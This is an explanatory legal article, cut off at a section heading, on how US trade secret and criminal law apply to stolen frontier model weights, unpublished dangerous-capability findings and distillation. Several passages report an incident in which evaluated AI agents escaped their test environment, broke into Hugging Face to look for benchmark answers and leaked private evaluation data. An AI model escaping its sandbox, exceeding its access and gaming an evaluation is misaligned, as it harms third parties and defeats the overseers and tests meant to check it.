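# Legal protection for stolen model weights and dangerous-capability evaluation results

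## Model weights, capability findings and the ways they can be taken

A company that trains a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, holds two kinds of information that could do harm in other hands. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. The second is what the company and its testers have learned about the model's dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Both can be taken as computer files. Whether taking them is a crime in the United States, or gives the company a claim in court, depends on statutes that Congress wrote mostly to deal with other things, such as industrial formulas, stolen goods, hacked computers and military secrets. The answer varies with who took the information, for what purpose, for whose benefit, and how much it was worth.

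### What weights are, and why a copy is nearly the whole model

A large language model is a very long series of arithmetic operations on the text it receives. The architecture determines the operations and their order, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them in a huge number of small steps until the output is good. The developer saves the final weights as a set of files, which make up the model together with the code that runs them.

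Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. In its study of how to secure them, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Anyone reproducing such a model would need the computing power to train it, as well as the training data and methods. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know and that a thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

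The thief can also use the model without the developer's supervision. A developer that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, filter requests and close accounts, but it cannot apply these controls to a copy on somebody else's machines.

Someone who steals a model's weights still lacks the ability to make the next model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep weights in one guarded place, while the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. The weights reveal only some of that know-how. A stolen model also becomes outdated. The researchers note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so rivals who train their own models keep getting closer to what the thief has.

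Exfiltration is copying information out of its holder's systems without permission. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for the defender because so large a transfer is easier to notice. Once the transfer is complete, very little can be done. The owner still has the original, so there is nothing to return, every copy is as good as the first, and the company can't cancel the weights as it could a stolen password. The US government wrote that exfiltrated weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously" in an export rule that required a licence to send weights to users in other countries (quoted in Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*). The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) add in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a theft could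 badly weaken the government's own response to a dangerous model. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model would not affect the stolen copy.

### Known leaks

RAND reported in 2024 that the weights of a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA. Meta had offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023, about a week after the announcement, someone posted them publicly. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the copy seems to have come from an outsider the company had trusted with the weights, and neither model was closely held before the leak.

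No theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have become public by December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to announce a theft, and a developer that discovers one may prefer not to disclose it.

The insider cases that have surfaced concern other material. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about AI infrastructure (SecureWorld, *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China*, 2026). OpenAI has alleged that a former employee sent more than 100 files on an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). The same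 month, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room to capture talk about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The two OpenAI cases are still accusations. Together, the three cases suggest that people with lawful access will take what they can reach, whether by copying files or by recording conversations.

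A developer can also gain much of a model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Because distillation doesn't copy the weights, it raises different legal questions from copying a file.

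### What a dangerous-capability evaluation produces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators generally want to know the most the model can do, so they may remove its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, without the filters that normally stop customers from using the models for high-risk cyber work (OpenAI, 2026). In each task, the model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called the "flag". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that before that run, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks.

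Even the score from a dangerous-capability test can show a thief which model is worth stealing. The tasks and their solutions are also sensitive, because they lose their value as a test once a model can look up the answers. OpenAI's agents (models working through a task on their own, with tools) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for ExploitGym solutions.

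Testers also learn which instructions, which tools and how much computing time bring out a capability. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with better preparation, so a misuser would want to know what that preparation was. Transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, can contain a working procedure if the model succeeded. While getting out of their test environment, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that companies use to manage software packages. OpenAI told the vendor, but until the flaw was repaired, the transcript would have helped anyone trying to break into another company that ran the program. The equivalent in biology would be a transcript in which the model correctly fixes a failing step in the production of a pathogen, and no vendor could issue a repair to make that information useless.

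Developers publish part of what they learn. A risk report from Anthropic, for instance, has a chapter on the production of known chemical and biological weapons that covers the threat, the models' current capabilities and the company's countermeasures. The term "capability findings" here means what developers leave unpublished, including scores, transcripts and working procedures.

More people hold capability findings than hold weights. Besides the developer, outside evaluators may have them. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises after the July incident, studying what the agents had done. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact their report before publication,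 so they presumably know things that the public version omits. Government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, sustains long cyber operations. Companies that only store evaluation data hold some of the material too. During the incident, agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a dataset that anyone could read.

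Weights and capability findings differ in commercial value, which matters a good deal legally. Weights are very expensive to produce, and anyone who has them can sell their use. A finding such as a working procedure for producing a pathogen may be worthless to the company's honest competitors and still be more dangerous than the weights.

### Some legal vocabulary

In American law, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt every fact that an offence requires, known as its elements. One element of trade secret theft is that the thing taken was a trade secret, meaning information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. If the prosecutor fails to prove even one element, the defendant is not guilty of that offence, however much damage the act did.

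Most serious offences include a mental element, meaning what the defendant knew or intended. Section 1832 of the federal criminal code punishes someone who takes a trade secret intending to economically benefit anyone other than its owner. Section 1831, economic espionage, covers much the same acts but requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Depending on what they knew or intended, a person who copies a file could be guilty under either section, both or neither. OpenAI describes its agents' actions in the July incident as ones "that no human directed", and it is hard to see whose intention a prosecutor could have pointed to.

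Attempt and conspiracy are also crimes, so a person can be charged even if the theft fails. In early 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice charged a group of Silicon Valley engineers with conspiracy, theft and attempted theft under section 1832. Each count carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

In a civil case, the injured party can sue without a prosecutor's agreement and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. The court can award damages or issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. Both remedies work well against a business that wants to go on trading, but badly against someone who has posted a file to the internet for a cause. That person may have no money, and obeying an injunction does not remove the file from strangers' computers. Breaking a confidentiality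 agreement also leads to a civil claim, usually under state law, and is not a crime in itself.

Only Congress, not the courts, can create federal crimes. States have their own laws on theft, computer crime and trade secrets, and the same act may break both state and federal law. Federal law gets most of the attention in this field because weights and evaluation results tend to be taken across state or national borders.

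Under the rule of lenity, a court that cannot resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute reads it in the defendant's favour, on the ground that people deserve fair warning and that defining crimes is the legislature's job. The Supreme Court applied a related rule in *McBoyle v. United States* in 1931. McBoyle had moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines, and the statute covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Court held that ordinary people would take this to mean things that run on land, and overturned the conviction. Congress later added aircraft to the statute. A prosecutor who argues that a file of numbers counts as "goods" can expect a similar objection, though the Court has often reserved lenity for serious ambiguity that remains after every other method of reading the text has been tried.

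### Five test cases

Five hypothetical cases show how the statutes differ. In each, the developer is American and has published neither the weights nor the findings. An insider is someone with lawful access to the information, whether an employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator.

- The departing engineer works for the developer and has access to the weights of its best model. Before resigning, the engineer copies them and takes them to a rival start-up, which plans to build a product on them.
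- The ideological leaker is also an employee with access to the weights, and believes that powerful AI should belong to everyone. The leaker posts the weights online for anyone to download, and neither asks for money nor receives any.
- In the evaluator's leak, an employee of an outside testing organisation passes on unpublished findings about a model's biological or cyber capability. They include transcripts with working procedures.
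- The foreign intruder works for another state and has never had permission to be on the developer's systems. The intruder breaks in over the network and copies both the weights and the findings.
- The worried employee thinks the developer is hiding how dangerous its model is. This employee takes capability findings and gives them to a regulator or to a journalist.

The departing engineer and the ideological leaker might use the same commands to take the weights and differ only in purpose. A statute whose application depends on economic benefit may treat them quite differently, even though the leaker gives far more people access to the weights.

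Specialists worry most about foreign intruders. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance. Some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, but a deterrence strategy is not an obvious product for such a firm. Criminal law is hard to use against foreign intruders, who may commit several offences and never come within reach of an American court.

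Worried employees present the opposite problem, because the law may apply to people the public would rather protect. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a few employees fear that their company's new system threatens national security. They could warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

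## When model weights count as a trade secret

Trade secret law covers information however its owner stores it, so it is the most natural protection for model weights. Section 1839(3) of the federal criminal code defines a trade secret for both the crimes in sections 1831 and 1832 and the civil claim that Congress added in 2016. Information qualifies if it is of a listed type, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Villasenor (2025), a law professor, told a House subcommittee in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* that nearly every state has a similar definition, taken from a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

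### Information that nobody can read

The definition covers "scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", whether tangible or intangible, and mentions programs and codes by name. Model weights are numbers that make a computer produce useful text, so they are technical information on any ordinary reading. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, takes the view that frontier weights "comfortably" meet the whole definition, as compiled software has for years.

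Weights are an unusual secret because developers can run a model without being able to say what most of its numbers do. Villasenor considers a similar case, in which an AI system develops an algorithm by itself. An employee has the system write out a description of the algorithm, resigns without reading it, and later builds a competing product from it. When the employee leaves, no human knows the secret. Villasenor thinks it is still a trade secret, because the statute's test is about what other people don't know, and nothing in it requires the owner to know the secret. The same reasoning applies to weights that their owner doesn't understand.

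An owner who sues must still describe the secret in enough detail for the defendant and the court to know what it is. That is hard for an algorithm that nobody understands but easier for weights, because the developer can identify a particular file by its hash, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. If the thief has trained the stolen model a little further, the hashes will differ, and the developer will have to compare the two sets of weights to show that one came from the other.

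### How good the security has to be

The statute doesn't list the measures that count as reasonable. Courts usually look at whether the owner restricted access, used passwords and confidentiality agreements, and told employees what was secret. Frontier developers do all of this but admit that it would not stop every attacker. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face threats from nation states that "exceed what any single company can address alone". When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop attackers such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. A defence lawyer could quote such an admission as proof that the owner expected a certain attacker and chose not to defend against it.

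This argument would probably fail. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), two photographers flew over a chemical plant that had no roof yet and took pictures that could reveal a secret process for making methanol. A federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to build a temporary roof at great expense, because an owner need not guard against spying that is unanticipated, undetectable or unpreventable. AI developers anticipate state hackers, so they would have to argue that the spying was undetectable or unpreventable.

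A later decision, *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), gives more weight to cost. Under Judge Posner's reasoning, an owner should take precautions whose benefits exceed their costs, but the law doesn't demand perfect security. This helps a developer facing a foreign intelligence service, but it also sets a higher standard for weights than for, say, a customer list. Beck Reed Riden cites a reported cost of more than $2 billion for developing GPT-5. A court might well expect a company with that much at stake to limit how much data leaves its servers and to require two people to approve any copying of the weights, since it can afford both measures.

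A developer is therefore more likely to lose protection through an ordinary lapse than through failing to stop theft by a state. Such lapses include giving hundreds of employees unneeded access to the weights or leaving a former contractor's account open. A lapse matters most if the thief used it, as the departing engineer or the ideological leaker might.

Courts may eventually have an official standard for judging whether a developer protected its model weights adequately. Lawfare reports that section 6601 of the annual defense act directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. The guidance would not bind a judge in a trade secret case, but either party could cite it, and a developer that had followed it would have a good answer to a claim that it was careless.

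Developers may also share weights with a cloud company that hosts them or an outside evaluator who needs them for tests that the public interface does not allow. Sharing doesn't end a trade secret if the recipients have a duty to keep it. The Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the owner's right ends on disclosure to people who have no such duty, so a developer that lets an evaluator download weights without a confidentiality agreement risks losing trade secret protection as well as control of the weights. Meta's LLaMA was a borderline case even before it leaked, because researchers could get the weights by applying. The more people a company approves, and the less it checks them, the harder it is to argue that the weights are secret.

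Villasenor recommends that government agencies give an express assurance of confidentiality when they receive disclosures. The Supreme Court decided in 2019 that business information given under such an assurance, and kept private by its owner, is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. Villasenor is still wary of sharing too much. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have made developers report how they protected their weights, and Villasenor thinks a government database of those reports would have been a prime target for hackers.

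### Value to someone who could profit

From 1996 to 2016, the federal definition of a trade secret required information to derive its value from not being known to "the public". The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 replaced "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from disclosing or using the information.

The old wording, which referred to "the public", caused difficulty in *United States v. Lange* (2002), a case about stolen data on aircraft brakes. The appeals court pointed out that engineers and scientists know many things the general public doesn't. Avogadro's number, a basic constant in chemistry, is not a trade secret even though few people could state it. The court left the meaning of "the public" open because the brake data would have qualified as a trade secret on any reading. Congress later settled the matter by making the test whether people who could make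 money from the information already know it.

The change makes little difference to weights, which neither the general public nor rival laboratories know. It does exclude techniques that every AI company knows, such as standard model architectures, even if most people have never heard of them. It also means that somebody other than the owner must be able to profit from the information. Weights easily meet this requirement, because the start-up that the departing engineer joins could sell access to the model the following week. The requirement is much harder to meet for capability findings.

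The weights' value must also come from their secrecy. A developer can charge for access to a model because nobody else can run it, and would lose much of that income if everyone had the weights. The cost of training is evidence of this value but not the legal test, since a company could spend heavily on a model that turned out to be useless.

The statute covers value that is "actual or potential", so an unreleased internal model can have the required value even though it earns nothing directly. A competitor would presumably pay a good deal for a model better than anything on the market. Such a model may be the clearest trade secret of all, since no outsider has ever queried it.

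It is less clear that the weights of a superseded model count as a trade secret. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months or so, a rival could match a three-year-old model with roughly a twentieth of the computing power it originally took, and might not need to if a free model already performed as well. The owner could reply that the old weights still reveal design choices, or that an attacker could use them to look for ways around the current model's safeguards. A court might accept this, but the secret would be worth much less. A model that can help someone grow a pathogen can still do so when no customer would pay for it, so an old model could lose its legal protection while it was still dangerous.

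The remaining requirement is that others can't readily ascertain the information by proper means, and weights easily meet it. Training starts from random values, so even a rival with the same data and code would end up with different weights.

### Weights that are already public

Weights that the developer has released openly are not secret, even if the licence forbids certain uses. Other parts of the same model may still qualify as trade secrets. Villasenor notes that a company that calls its model "open" may publish the weights but withhold the training data, source code and methods.

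An ideological leaker who steals weights and posts them online can't use the posting as a defence, because the weights were a trade secret when the leaker took them. People who download them afterwards may have that defence. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused a preliminary injunction against Bunner, who had republished a program that revealed how the film industry encrypted DVDs. By the time the industry sued, so many other websites carried the program that the encryption method had probably stopped being a secret. The court added that an obscure or brief posting need not destroy a secret if potential competitors haven't learned of it. A developer may therefore keep its protection if it finds its weights on a little-known server and gets them removed within hours, but probably not if it finds them on file-sharing networks a week after the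 leak.

Federal civil law also applies to people who acquire a secret from someone else, if they knew or had reason to know that it was improperly obtained. Beck Reed Riden points out that this rule suits secrets that pass between identifiable people or companies, and that nobody knows how it would apply to weights on a public site such as Hugging Face. Publicity about a leak gives downloaders more reason to know about it, but also makes it less likely that the weights are still secret.

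Copyright survives publication, but it is unclear whether it covers model weights. It protects original expression by a human author, and the individual weights are computed in training rather than chosen by a person. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that labour and expense do not make a work original, and the Copyright Act excludes processes and methods of operation. A developer could argue that its employees' choices of data and design shaped the weights, or that weights are part of a computer program, which the Act does protect. Meta relied on copyright in March 2023, when it asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a program for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, but no court ruled on the claim. A patent would require the owner to publish the invention. Developers therefore depend mainly on trade secrecy, which a leak can end.

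### Distillation

Distillation is a borderline case because the weights never leave the developer's machines. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distilling another company's model against that company's terms. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the most detailed public report of this came from Anthropic, which said that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its models.

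The case for calling this trade secret theft starts from section 1839(6), which lists misrepresentation among the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names to get around a geographic block is plainly misrepresenting something. Beck Reed Riden finds further support in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. Although no single quote was secret, the court held that taking so many by machine could still be improper, and compared it to photographing a secret from the air, as in the DuPont case. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated the secret.

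But section 1839(6) also excludes reverse engineering from improper means. Anyone may buy a product, study how it works and build a competing one, and a distiller who pays for access can claim to be doing the same. Breaking the terms of service doesn't obviously change this. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build imitation frontier models, but this restricts how customers use the outputs and doesn't oblige them to keep anything secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that a licence term against reverse engineering did not make the practice an improper means under that state's law. Beck Reed Riden considers the effect of an AI company's terms an open question.

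The owner's case seems stronger on the false accounts than on identifying the secret. In *Compulife* the quotes came from a confidential database, and a large enough collection of them reproduced part of it. A distiller instead uses a model's answers to train new weights that differ from the original ones. The owner would have to argue that the secret is the model's ability as a whole, which it has never released except through controlled access. That reasonably describes what the distiller is after, but the owner also sells that ability to the public every day. A court could accept the theory for reasoning that the owner hides from users and reject it for ordinary answers.

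Distillation would also be hard to prove. An accused company can say that it used the other model only to check its own, which also involves sending many questions and saving the answers. Under cross-examination in a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted that the AI company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

US officials have mostly described distillation as a Chinese campaign. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).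 The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that they had extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

The advisory calls distillation a legitimate technique and describes the unauthorised access as a violation of the American companies' terms of use, a milder charge than theft. Some of its details would also need explaining in court. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. China rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson attributing the country's progress to "technological self-reliance".

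### Bills in Congress

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, doubts that existing trade secret and anti-hacking law can handle industrial-scale model extraction by firms with state ties. The main proposal to address this is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which two Republicans introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026.

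As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train other models. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, from coordinated accounts, or from a match with the timetable of another model's development. Training that complies with the owner's terms is exempt. The bill defines an owner as an American person or company with enough trade secret, copyright, patent, contractual or other rights to control access to the model, and does not specify which of these rights protects a model.

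H.R. 8283 would not change the definition of a trade secret. The State Department would identify the foreign entities responsible for attacks, and those entities would face export controls and sanctions, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). An American company that distilled a rival's model would not face them, so the bill would not cover the conduct Musk described. Despite its title, the bill also seems to miss the theft of weights, because it defines an attack in terms of querying a model, while the foreign intruder in the test cases copies a file. A model that the developer has never offered to anyone may not even count as closed-source, because that definition refers to access through an interface.

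Maldonado supports the bill but objects to making sanctions depend on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies write and change as they like. Maldonado would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The public list of attackers is also a worry, because the government would probably have to rely on what AI companies told it, and a wrongly listed firm might never see the evidence. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, and explicit protection for academic research and security testing.

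The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, by 43 votes to 0 according to the legislative tracker The Lobby (2026). The next day, the White House science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The bill then appears to have stalled. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The government doesn't need a new law to put companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. As of mid-October, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

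Other bills would help companies defend themselves. One would let AI developers share more information about distillation and other security threats (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). In October 2026, Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed another, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. A developer could ignore the standards without penalty, but a defendant in a trade secret case might then argue that a reasonable owner would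 have followed them.

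## Theft of trade secrets: the civil claim, the crime and past cases over code

When someone takes weights that qualify as a trade secret, the developer can sue under section 1836 of the federal criminal code, and a prosecutor can bring charges under section 1832. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended someone to benefit economically, but the developer can win without proving why the defendant took the weights.

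### The civil claim

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner has to show that the defendant misappropriated a trade secret. The secret must also relate to a product or service used, or meant to be used, in trade between states or with other countries. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy, and disclosing or using a secret that one knows was acquired that way. The departing engineer and the ideological leaker would both be liable because both broke a duty to keep the weights secret. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

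A court can order the engineer not to use or disclose the weights and order the start-up to delete them. The Act forbids injunctions that prevent the engineer from taking the new job, and any conditions on the work must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the engineer knows. Even if the developer gets its files back, the engineer may therefore still use years of experience in training models to help a rival.

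If the developer fears that the engineer will hide the files or flee, it can ask a court for a seizure order without warning the engineer. The Congressional Research Service, in *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), calls this perhaps the law's most distinctive feature. The judge must first find that an ordinary restraining order would not be enough. Federal officers then take the drives, and the court holds a hearing within seven days. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the developer. A Senate committee expected courts to use the procedure against people who were about to leave the country or pass the secret on. It might work against the engineer while the drives are still at home, or against the leaker before the upload starts.

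The owner can also recover its actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment of the defendant that the loss does not already cover. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that sum again as punishment, plus lawyers' fees. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera*, engineers had taken source code and documents for two-way radios from Motorola to a Chinese competitor. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld $135.8 million in compensation under the Act and another $271.6 million as punishment.

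A developer suing over weights would probably claim the training costs that the thief avoided, and courts disagree about such claims. In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), the Seventh Circuit upheld $140 million for the development costs that a rival software company had saved. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out about $285 million in avoided costs. The owner in that case still had its software, the secret had kept its value, and an injunction had stopped the rival from using it. If a court stopped a start-up within weeks from using stolen weights, the start-up could cite *Syntel* to argue that it owes the developer very little. A leaker who posted the weights publicly couldn't make this argument, because posting them destroys their secrecy, but probably couldn't pay the damages.

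None of these remedies can ensure that every copy of the stolen weights is recovered or deleted. An injunction binds the defendants and people who knowingly act with them, but not strangers who download the weights from a file-sharing network. Officers who seize a drive can't tell whether it held the only copy. A start-up that deletes the weights as ordered may still keep a second model that it trained on their outputs, and the developer would need new evidence to find out.

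It can also be hard to hold a rival laboratory responsible for what its new employees took. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in a case much like that of the departing engineer. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares and resigned three days later. It also alleged that Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets and trying to cover it up.

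xAI sued OpenAI as well, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed the trade secret claims. As Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains, xAI had alleged no facts that connected OpenAI's own conduct to what the former employees supposedly took. Nothing suggested that OpenAI had induced the theft, and xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the material or built it into anything. The ruling does not decide whether the employees took anything. Had the claims survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets, which the law firm expects to be among the hardest questions in such cases. It should be easier with stolen weights than with a stolen training method, because experts can compare two sets of weights directly.

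### The elements of section 1832

To convict someone under section 1832, a prosecutor must prove that the thing taken was a trade secret, with the same link to commerce that the civil claim requires, and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it. The defendant must also have intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and must have intended or known that the offense would injure the owner.

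Courts disagree about how much the defendant must know about the secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that the defendant need only know the information was proprietary, or belonged to someone else. The Sixth Circuit accepted this view in *United States v. You* (2023), but some trial courts have required proof that the defendant knew the information had the general features of a trade secret. An employee who had to pass several security checks to reach the weights would have trouble denying either kind of knowledge.

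The required link to commerce was a serious obstacle until 2012, because the secret had to relate to a product that the owner sold or otherwise put on the market. An appeals court overturned a programmer's conviction because the bank used the stolen trading software only internally. Congress then changed the wording. A developer that keeps its best model to itself, but uses it to write code for the products it sells, can now probably meet the commerce requirement.

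Injury to the owner is easier to prove. The committee that drafted the law wrote that the defendant need not act out of malice, and that it is enough to be practically certain of causing the owner some disadvantage. The prosecutor does not have to show that the owner lost money. The engineer and the leaker both know that a developer is worse off when other people have its weights.

The forbidden acts include downloading, photographing, uploading and sending a secret, even if the owner still has the original. The Justice Department interprets them to include memorising a secret and using it later. A researcher could easily remember a training technique, though nobody could memorise the weights of a frontier model. The section also covers people who receive or possess a secret knowing that someone stole it.

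The departing engineer's conduct fits every element. The start-up plans to build a product on the weights, which is an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. The benefit only has to be intended, so the engineer would be guilty even if the start-up refused the files. If the start-up accepts them knowing they were stolen, it commits the offence too, since the section applies to companies. Its fine could reach $5 million or three times the secret's value to the start-up, whichever is greater. That value includes the research and design costs the start-up avoided, so the maximum fine for frontier weights could be billions of dollars.

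### Whether the leaker intends an economic benefit

A case under section 1832 is doubtful against an ideological leaker who gives the weights away. The Justice Department accepts in its manual on intellectual property crimes that prosecutors can't use the section against someone "who does not intend for anyone to gain economically from the theft".

A prosecutor would argue that the leaker does intend such a gain, but for other people. The statute refers to the economic benefit of "anyone other than the owner" and doesn't require the thief to be paid or to know who will benefit. People who download the weights get for nothing what the developer's customers pay for, and some of them will build businesses on the model. The leaker believes that powerful AI should belong to everyone, and so presumably wants people to be able to use it. A jury may also infer that people intend the obvious results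 of what they do.

Prosecutors have won a guilty plea on somewhat similar facts. In 2003 a student, Igor Serebryany, admitted trade secret theft under section 1832 after sending documents about DirecTV's access cards to a website used by people who wanted satellite television without paying. He had come across the documents while working for a copying service and does not seem to have made any money from them. He received five years' probation. The documents could clearly benefit others by helping them avoid paying for a subscription, but because Serebryany pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether Congress meant this kind of benefit.

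The defence would start with the wording of section 1832. Congress required the defendant to intend to convert the secret to someone's economic benefit, but only to be "intending or knowing" that the owner would be injured. In section 1831, on economic espionage, it used "intending or knowing" for the benefit as well. The difference suggests that under section 1832 it isn't enough to know that somebody will profit. Otherwise the requirement would exclude very few people, because a trade secret is by definition something that others could profit from, and almost anyone who publishes one knows that somebody may do so. If a court still found the text ambiguous, the rule of lenity would favour the leaker.

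The defence seems to have the better argument that knowledge alone is not enough. Whether that argument would protect the leaker depends on what the leaker wanted, and the best evidence of that would probably be the leaker's own messages. A post inviting small companies to stop paying for the model would give a prosecutor most of what the intent element requires. It would be much harder to convict someone who wrote only that the public should be able to inspect a dangerous model, even if thousands of businesses then used the weights and the leak did the same damage.

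Section 1832 works better against people who try to make money from a leak. Parts of the source code for two versions of Windows appeared online in 2004, and William Genovese offered copies for sale through a website. He argued that the definition of a trade secret was too vague to apply to code already circulating on the internet. The court disagreed, citing evidence that he understood the code was not generally known. Genovese pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. Someone who sold copies of model weights in the first days after a leak would be in a similar legal position.

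### Attempts and conspiracies

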